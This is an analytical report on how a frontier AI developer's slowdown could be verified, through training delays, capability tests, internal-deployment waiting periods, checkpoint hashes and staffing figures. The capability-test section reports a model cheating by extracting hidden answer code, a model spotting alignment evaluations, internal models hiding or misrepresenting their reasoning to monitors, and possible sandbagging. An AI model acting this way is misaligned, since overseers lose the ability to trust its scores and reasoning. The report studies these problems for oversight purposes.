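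In this model, a six-week delay to pre-training sets progress back by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The setback is small because of software overhang. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the delayed run starts with better methods, and every later run can use nearly everything they would have discovered without the delay.

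Suppose a company postpones a 100-day training run by 42 days. If its methods double in efficiency each year, they improve by about 8% during the wait (2^(42/365) ≈ 1.08), so the company can reach the same effective compute in about 92 days of training. The run then ends 134 days after the original start date, which makes the model 34 days late instead of 42. If methods improve twice as fast, they gain about 17% during the wait and the model is only 27 days late. This faster rate is plausible, since *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic's overall progress is running at about twice its historical speed.

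This still leaves a delay of about a month. But if the dangerous capability will come from a later model, and the company starts that model's run on the original date, the delay matters only to the extent that it slowed the research in between. The researchers had to use the old model for 34 more days. If the new model would have made them 7% faster, they lost 7% of 34 days, or about 2.4 days of research.

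The 7% is invented and happens to give a result close to the AI Futures Project's. If the new model made research 20% faster, the loss would be about a week. The effect would also be much larger if every later run slipped too, or if the delayed run was the one that produced the dangerous model. The second possibility is plausible for a group that expects a Superhuman AI Researcher within about a year. So the true effect could well be several times larger than two or three days.

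In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to study a different measure. They give a similar explanation for their modest result, which is that research continues with the best AI model already in use, and that model is only slightly behind the new one. A delay that recurs with every new AI model has a larger effect than a single postponement. Lifland projects that even a 14-day wait before using each new model for research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks.

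### Whether the overhang cancels the gain

Delaying a training run may be worthwhile even if improvements pile up during the delay and then arrive all at once. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this argument about a proposed limit on how good pre-trained models may become. They accept that the limit would create such an overhang, but argue that it would do net harm only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained first. They add that there may be no burst if the limit lasts or the companies lift it gradually.

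In the example above, the delay adds 34 days before the new model exists, which safety researchers can use to improve their tests and security staff can use to protect the weights. The training recipe also ends up 8% better than it would have been, which is hardly a dangerous jump. A long delay looks like a worse trade-off. After a year, the accumulated methods would be worth at least a doubling of effective compute, and the company could apply them all in one run.

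The risk that someone steals the unused methods doesn't depend on when the runs resume, which is one reason Lifland wants companies to slow both the runs and improvements to the methods. But Larsen and colleagues concede that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang of some kind. For instance, a company that moves chips from research to customers can move them back.

On this view, Anthropic's delay is probably worthwhile. Six weeks is too short for much of an overhang to build up, and Anthropic says it will use the time for security and alignment work that needs to be done before the next model exists. Almost all of the benefit comes from that work, not from dangerous capabilities arriving later, and a rival would have to check the work separately.

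### What a delay costs the company

A rival can still learn something about a company's intentions from a delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's two or three days, which refers to the change in when the dangerous capability arrives, while Amodei is talking about competition between companies. A company that releases its next model a month late may lose customers to whoever releases first, even if the date of the dangerous capability hardly moves.

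Anthropic also announced the delay at an awkward time. It had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the new shareholders that the next product would be late because of safety concerns. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead many times before.

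If each company is waiting for another to slow down first, rivals have good reason to care when one accepts a loss for the sake of safety, because that company is a better prospect for an agreement than one that has only signed letters. The loss has to be real, though. A company that was between training runs anyway gives up nothing by announcing a pause, and a company whose model wasn't good enough to sell gives up little by shelving it.

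The simplest remedy would be for companies to file their schedules with a third party before anyone has a reason to change them. Anthropic has done something similar by accident, because its January start date is public. If it postpones the run again, anyone who can confirm whether training has begun can measure the second delay, which nobody outside the company could do with the first.

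## Results of capability tests

Capability tests measure directly how capable a company's models are becoming, whereas training compute and run schedules are indirect clues. A tester gives a model a set of tasks, counts how many it completes and compares the result with earlier models' results. If a company's scores stopped rising, a rival might reasonably conclude that the company had slowed down.

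Capability tests are useful partly because a score reflects all the inputs together. If a company freezes its compute but finds better methods, its compute figures stay flat while its scores go up. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 was clearly better at coding. Lifland considers capability measurements necessary for some pacing proposals and highly desirable for all of them.

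### What the current tests measure

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR tracks on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

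probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

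METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and had a horizon of about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

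Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend, though it is only one data point.

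Epoch also calculates the index for separate fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A rival worried about AI that builds better AI should probably pay more attention to the software score than to the overall one.

Neither measure so far shows any sign that the frontier as a whole has slowed down. Flat scores from one company would show that it had stopped improving its models only if it had submitted its best model, the test was hard enough to register an improvement, and the model did as well as it could. At the end of 2026, all three conditions are doubtful.

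### Stronger models that the public hasn't seen

METR publishes time horizons only for public models, so its results leave out the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that these models are far more powerful than anything the companies sell, and that both companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release.

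The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

The gap between public and private models can also change, which is worse for a rival than a constant gap. If a company that normally releases each model three months after finishing it decides to wait nine months, its public scores will stay flat for half a year, even if its researchers are improving their models as fast as ever. Something like this could soon happen. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

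A company could address this by reporting scores for its best internal model, but the rival would have to trust that the company had no better one. This is similar to the problem of undeclared chips, because an auditor can confirm the reported model's score without learning whether the company has a better model.

### When tests run out of hard tasks

If a model already passes nearly all of a test, a better model can't score much higher. METR's tests are close to this point. The newest models failed relatively few tasks even in the larger set that METR introduced in January. METR called the set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

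The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra says it has become very hard to tell different levels of capability apart. If the next model had a true horizon of 50 hours, about four times the estimate for Opus 4.6, METR might not be able to show that it was better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are still becoming harder to measure.

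When direct measurement fails, people extrapolate, for instance by predicting a model's time horizon from its score on Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such predictions with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

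Some of this difference is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and models do worse on messier work. But a company could therefore publish two honest sets of results, one showing very rapid progress and the other much slower. A rival who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that the company had slowed down.

Epoch's index should be less vulnerable to saturation, since it draws on many tests and Epoch can add harder ones. Epoch has also started to publish the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5, so the ranking of two of the world's best-known models is still quite uncertain. A model's score can also change. Lee gave Astra 166 points overall, three fewer than it had in November. That drop is more than half the lead with which Fable 5.2 set its record. A change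 in Epoch's statistical method probably explains only part of the drop, since it moved the scores of recent models by about one point on average.

Another difficulty is that equal increases in a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. It is therefore much easier to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that improved its models at a steady rate would appear to progress quickly up to a horizon of about 30 minutes and then slow down. The leading companies have already passed that point, so this mostly matters for judging developers that are further behind.

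### Why a score is only a minimum

If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability to do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few tokens to finish. METR tries to rule out such problems with the setup by adjusting it on a small group of practice tasks before the real test, but nobody can be sure of having found the setup in which a model performs best.

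A capability test score shows that a model can do at least as much as it did on the test. To prove it has slowed down, a company needs to establish an upper limit on what its models can do, which Scher says isn't currently feasible.

Even the minimum is reliable only if the tester catches models that cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. Two testers with different rules about cheating could therefore disagree about whether a company's models had improved.

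Models have also become good at noticing tests. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to Mills, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Scher concludes that the field has no evaluation techniques robust to models that notice they are being tested.

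Suspecting a test is very different from deliberately failing it, and the 96% comes from tests of a model's behavior, not its capabilities. But a model that did hide some of its ability would produce the flat score that a rival hopes to see. The company might be fooled too, and report a false result in good faith.

An agreement to slow down would also change what companies want from tests. Companies now want high scores because they attract customers, so they work hard to find the test setup in which their model scores best. If low scores became proof that they had kept the agreement, they would have much less reason to look for it.

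### How long a change of pace takes to show

Even an honest test of a company's best model would take months to reveal a slowdown. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, and each reading is uncertain by a factor of two. If the company halves its pace, the indicator will double every eight months. After four months, it will have risen by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2, a difference well within the error. The gap will match the uncertainty in a reading only after eight months, when the indicator will have doubled rather than quadrupled.

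More generally, let D be the old doubling time, u the factor by which a reading is uncertain, and k the new pace as a fraction of the old one. Then:

time until the slowdown shows = D × log₂(u) / (1 − k)

With the same four-month doubling time and the same uncertainty, a complete stop in progress would be detectable after four months, and a 25% cut in the rate of progress after sixteen months.

METR's estimate of 131 days is close to the four months in this example, and gives just under nine months for a halving of pace. But progress has probably sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, and its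 interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The interval was this wide even though METR had far better access than any rival would.

If time horizons have sped up by the same factor of two, they now double about every 65 days. If a company halved its pace now, the change would show after a little over four months, or three to seven months given METR's interval. The company would only be back to the speed of 2024 and 2025.

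Assuming that the error is only a factor of two is also optimistic. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the central estimate (66 hours against 12). With that much uncertainty, nobody could rule out that a company was still on the old trend until the trend was 5.5 times the company's score, which would take about ten and a half months at the current pace. A company that halved its pace in December 2026 couldn't show that it had slowed down until October 2027. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the Superhuman AI Researcher might already exist.

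Random errors in capability tests matter less for a company that releases models often, because they partly cancel over several readings. An error that shifts every reading in the same direction matters even less, since it leaves the trend unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

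But some errors do affect the trend. If METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time would be wrong, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks in January also shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised the measured pace of progress by about a quarter. Readings are often missing too, since METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips models. At one point its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

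### An unexplained gain as a warning

Capability tests are better at showing that a company has broken an agreement than that it has kept one, and Scher proposes using them to detect violations. If an agreement restricts both compute and research to hold capabilities where they are, a clear rise in capability indicates that somebody is still making progress on at least one of them. Most of the problems with flat scores matter much less here, because a hidden best model, a test that is too easy or a model performing below its ability can make a score too low but not too high.

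Tests should also reveal a breach sooner than they could confirm compliance. Suppose a company promised a complete pause but continued at the current pace, with its time horizon doubling every 65 days. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is only 2.3 times the lower end of its interval. With the same uncertainty, the company's score would be clearly above the promised level after about eleven weeks. A company that kept the promise would need more than five months to show that it had left the old trend.

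Scher cautions that such a gain can't be definitive evidence and only indicates a need for further investigation. Researchers have no good way to predict how capable a model should be given the compute and research behind it, so a modest gain might not be suspicious. A large gain may also have an innocent explanation. The company may have released a model that it finished before the agreement began, or given an old model better tools. An investigator could find out when the company trained the model, and could test the previous model with the new tools.

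These tests work only if the testers have access to the model, so they would miss one developed entirely in secret. Outside testing is therefore most useful for checking a company that intends to sell its models, and it would give an earlier warning if the testers saw each model before release.

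## When new models are put to work inside the company

A new AI model's first users are usually the staff of the company that built it. A developer's use of its own model is called internal deployment. It often begins before customers get the model, and some models never reach customers. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, had access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public knew of it.

Internal deployment matters for pacing because a new model speeds up the research that produces the next one. It writes code for experiments, runs them and prepares training data. If its successor is better at this work, the model after that arrives even sooner. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes Amodei describing this process, called recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to write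 code that filters data, or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the extreme end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human taking part or understanding the result. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the loop already has a real effect. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, doesn't reach the present degree of acceleration until about March 2027.

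A company that wanted to slow down could keep its newest model out of its own research for a while. It would still train and sell models, but its researchers would keep using the older model.

### What a company could disclose

The simplest disclosure would be the date when staff first used a new model for ordinary work. Readers could compare it with the date training ended to see how long the company waited, if at all, before using the model, and with the release date to see how long the company used the model before releasing it.

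A rival could easily mistake a long gap between a model's first internal use and its release for restraint. Anthropic may soon have such a gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. That pause has no fixed end, but Anthropic's researchers will have to wait only two weeks before using a new model to improve the next one.

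A developer could also disclose how many AI agents are at work inside the company or how many tokens they process. A rising total is hard to interpret, because tokens get cheaper and a more capable model may need fewer of them for the same job. A very low total is more useful, because a new model that processed almost no tokens inside the company in its first month can't have done much research there, whatever staff were allowed to use it for.

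The list of permitted tasks comes closest to what a rival wants to know, but is also the hardest to check. A company might allow a new model to do safety research but not capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix the two, and think a regulator would find it very difficult to separate them, partly because the company knows so much more about the work than the regulator does.

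### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These include the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office.

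A rival would learn little from the summaries. They are confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. They concern the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could describe that risk fully without saying when its researchers began using a model or how much work it did for them. The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models the company released this year used fewer.

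New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After the governor signed it, lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Such a report might reveal that a company was using an unreleased model, but only after something had gone wrong.

Most duties in the EU's AI Act take effect when a company puts a model on the European market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them, while Meta has refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. This is closer to what a rival needs to judge whether a developer has slowed down than anything in the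 American laws. But the report is due when the model goes on the market, competitors don't receive it, and a model that never leaves the company may not need one.

Amodei wants the law to require companies to conduct a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Lifland supports both requirements. These requirements would cover unreleased models, but a risk assessment doesn't record how fast research is going.

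### The waiting period Amodei proposes

To limit the speed of research, Amodei proposes a waiting period, which some other writers call a deployment lag. A company that trained a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock quote his comparison of the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

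Anthropic has agreed to a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh adds that safety and security staff can use the model during those days. He also reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

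Investors don't seem to have expected the wait to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which also included the six-week delay to pre-training. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it gives rivals no reason to think Anthropic made a costly sacrifice.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the waits add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

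### How much time a wait would gain

Häggström's 84 days is an overestimate, as he would probably agree, because research doesn't stop during a wait. It continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research g times as fast as the old one did, then:

time lost per new model = length of the wait × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster, so that g is 1.2. During a 60-day wait, the researchers do as much work as they could have done in 50 days with the new model, so they lose ten days. This delays all later work by ten days, including the next model, and the wait for that model adds another ten. Over six models the company loses 60 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses a little over two days per model, or 14 days in all, which is a sixth of what Häggström allowed.

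The 20% figure is invented, but the totals happen to be close to the AI Futures Project's results for the first milestone below. All the estimates in the table come from the group's takeoff model.

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
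| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two sets of figures differ mainly because they measure the delay at different points. In the model, full automation of AI research comes first, then AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, then superintelligence. A company has to wait for more new models before it reaches a later milestone. Each wait also delays progress more as AI takes over the research, because g gets larger. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 30 days instead of ten. Lifland and colleagues note the same pattern in their results, where the policy has a larger effect if takeoff is fast.

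Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock isn't independent confirmation, because they ran the same model and would share its mistakes. Lifland calls his own figures highly uncertain. He also assumes that the 60 to 90 day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he considers generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real delay would be shorter if a company improved its models in many small steps and few of them counted as significant.

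Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't. In their results, a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, since the gain per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer (it is about 2.6 days for a 14-day wait).

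### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

A cap on research compute slows the same research but leaves the newest model available for it. Lifland and Dean compared caps with waiting periods in November and think caps are about as good or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. They would prefer both, but if one turned out to be much more feasible, they would push for that one.

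The main argument for a cap is that it works immediately. It limits experiments designed by humans as well as those designed by AI, so it would slow a company down even if new models added little to research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year, compared with Lifland's estimate of 3.5 to 5 months for the longer waiting period. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project, but the comparison is rough because they don't refer to exactly the same milestone.

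A waiting period slows progress more later than at first. Lifland and colleagues think a slowdown is most valuable late, when going too fast is riskier and the AI available for safety research is better. They modelled a much stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, this rule allowed faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

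A rule that keeps new models out of research also has a safety benefit that doesn't depend on the length of the delay. An AI that has no part in building its successor can't sabotage the work or give the successor its own goals, so the rule postpones that danger. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have little reason to object, because the rule will hardly slow anything down if they are right.

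With a nine-month rule, customers would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. Lifland and colleagues welcome this because society would have time to respond to a model before it began to speed up research. But if the wait applied only to the developer, a competitor could buy access to the new model and use it for research while the developer was still waiting. Lifland and Dean distinguish such internal waits from "uniform" ones, which also hold the model back from customers.

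A verified cap would be stronger evidence than a waiting period for a company that wants to know whether a rival has slowed down this year. A waiting period takes effect too gradually to show this, and Anthropic's is also too short. It may still be worth having as practice, which is one reason Lifland welcomes the 14-day trial.

### Checking a reported wait

An outsider would need to know when the 14 days began to confirm that a company had waited that long. "After training" is an unclear starting point because a training run produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and staff could start using one while training continued. The last checkpoint might differ very little from one saved a month earlier.

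*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short string of characters computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights, so filing it doesn't give away the model. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the filing, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, though the company could keep training it in the meantime. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency.

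The auditor could then check any model running inside the company by computing its hash and looking up the filing date. Using a model with no filing, or one filed too recently, would be a breach. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's but should be easier to enforce. Anthropic lets safety and security staff use the new model immediately, so an auditor has to decide whether a piece of work was really about safety. Under annawang's rule, almost any work other than testing would be a breach, whatever its purpose.

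Outsiders also need to know which models the wait covers. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never trigger a wait. annawang would instead compare each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger another wait.

An auditor would next need to confirm what the new model did during the wait, which requires records of its use. The compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose would be suitable. For each internal use of a model, they would record the model's name, the time, the number of tokens, any AI research jobs the model started and whether its output went into training. The auditor could search for the new model's name between the two dates and read a sample of the work. The training entry matters because data that a model produced during permitted work could still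 help to train its successor after the wait. The auditor would also need some assurance that the company had no undeclared chips.

A waiting period slows a company down only if the company would otherwise have used the model sooner. Suppose Anthropic's staff already spent ten days testing each new model before using it in research. The new rule would add four days, and if each model makes research 20% faster, that delay would set research back by less than a day per model. Anthropic could show how much difference the rule made by publishing, for its last several models, the date when training ended and the date when researchers began using them.

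## Staff numbers and the research done by AI

A company can also slow its research by taking people off it, and it could publish staffing figures to show that it had. The total number of employees is the easiest figure to give, but it includes sales and legal staff. The number of capabilities researchers is much closer to what a rival wants to know. A company could also report how many of them it had moved to safety work, how many it had hired and how many had left.

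### How many people can advance the frontier

Frontier developers seldom publish how many researchers they employ, so outsiders count the names credited on their models. Scher and colleagues did this for six developers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty:

| Developer | Model | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
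| Meta | Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 168 |

The lists credit 2,708 people in total. Anthropic and xAI gave too little detail to count, so Scher and colleagues estimate that all the top companies together have around 5,000 technical staff. The estimate is rough because each list covers a single model, the newest list is from August 2025, and the companies probably differ in whom they credit.

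Far fewer people may be essential. In 2025 David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, guessed that there were fewer than 150 people he would give a huge compute budget to build such a model. By contrast, tens of millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher's estimate of tens of thousands of relevant researchers is still low enough that a government could keep track of many of them.

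### Why a rival might trust staffing figures

A developer's staff leave more traces than its small experiments do. *How much technical talent is there* (2026) uses LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many machine learning researchers work at consulting firms, and a rival could do much the same for a frontier developer. Résumés are incomplete and often out of date. But if a company announced that it had moved half its researchers to other work and hardly any of their profiles changed, a rival would have good reason to ask why.

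The draft treaty cites a precedent for monitoring where AI researchers work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects so that their skills wouldn't spread.

Moving researchers to other work is also risky for a company. An excellent pre-training researcher may be mediocre at security, and may prefer joining a competitor to changing fields. The company can move chips back to research fairly quickly, but it can't easily replace a team that has left.

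People can also report what they have seen or refuse to take part. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level if governments made frontier research illegal, though he calls the figure speculative.

### What a transfer to safety work proves

Staffing figures would be imperfect evidence even if AI did none of the research, because job titles don't show exactly what people work on. A researcher who moves to a safety team and trains models to follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to customers. An auditor could judge such a transfer better from project records than from a list of titles, but many cases would still be borderline.

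A hiring freeze is also ambiguous. The company may have slowed down, run short of money, or found that AI now does the work it used to hire people for. The last explanation has become a serious possibility in 2026, and it would reduce headcount just as a real slowdown would.

### Anthropic's figures on AI labour

Anthropic could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines of production code it merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the tracing is incomplete and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

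The second figure, eight times as much merged code per engineer per day as in 2024, is a count of lines. If Claude wrote 80% of that code and people wrote the other 20% by hand, the typical engineer would be typing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024 (a fifth of eight) while also supervising Claude. That is hard to believe, so either Claude's share is well above 80% or much of the remainder isn't handwritten.

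The third figure comes from the March poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model. The wording sensibly excluded extra tools that people build only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

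### From lines of code to research speed

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. His simplest model is:

gain in a researcher's output = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because, in the model, AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job, which includes thinking and talking to colleagues. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

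Some of the extra code comes from using more lines to do the same task. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task (95% interval) when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is about 1.8, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. People also write code of little value, such as a program that charts all the tasks in a project. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

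Research speeds up less than the researchers do, because they need compute to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With no extra compute, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. So eight times as much code may mean less than twice as much research, even before correcting for padding. One reason, which Anthropic has found in its own work, is that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

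The problem with staff estimates is that people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of that, so the finding may apply less to Anthropic's staff, who are experienced with it. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

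### When half the researchers leave

Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and moves 500 of them to safety work. Over the same period, better AI doubles the output of the 500 who remain. The company has as much capabilities research labour as before (500 × 2 = 1,000), although its headcount figures accurately show that it halved its capabilities staff.

Such a doubling needn't take long. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Under Kwa's simplest model, each researcher's output therefore rose by a factor of √(8/2.5) ≈ 1.8 in half a year. This comparison is a little more reliable than the eightfold figure, because padding affects both quarters.

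Suppose AI gives no extra help. According to Greenblatt's formula, halving the labour would make research about 32% slower (0.5^0.55 ≈ 0.68). But Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which makes research about 64% faster (3^0.45 ≈ 1.64). After a year, the company would be doing research about 12% faster than before it moved anyone. Its progress might not be faster, because improvements get harder to find, but its research effort would not have halved.

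Even the 32% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that losing half the staff has the same effect as everyone working at half speed. But large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating, so losing half the staff would reduce output by less than half. The company would also choose whom to move. If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could lead the development of a frontier model, the company could move 500 researchers and keep nearly all of its most important people.

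### Better measures of the speed-up

The best way to measure how much AI helps would be a controlled trial in which some tasks are done with AI and others without it, but such trials have become difficult to run. In February, METR (2026) described its newest trial as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small.

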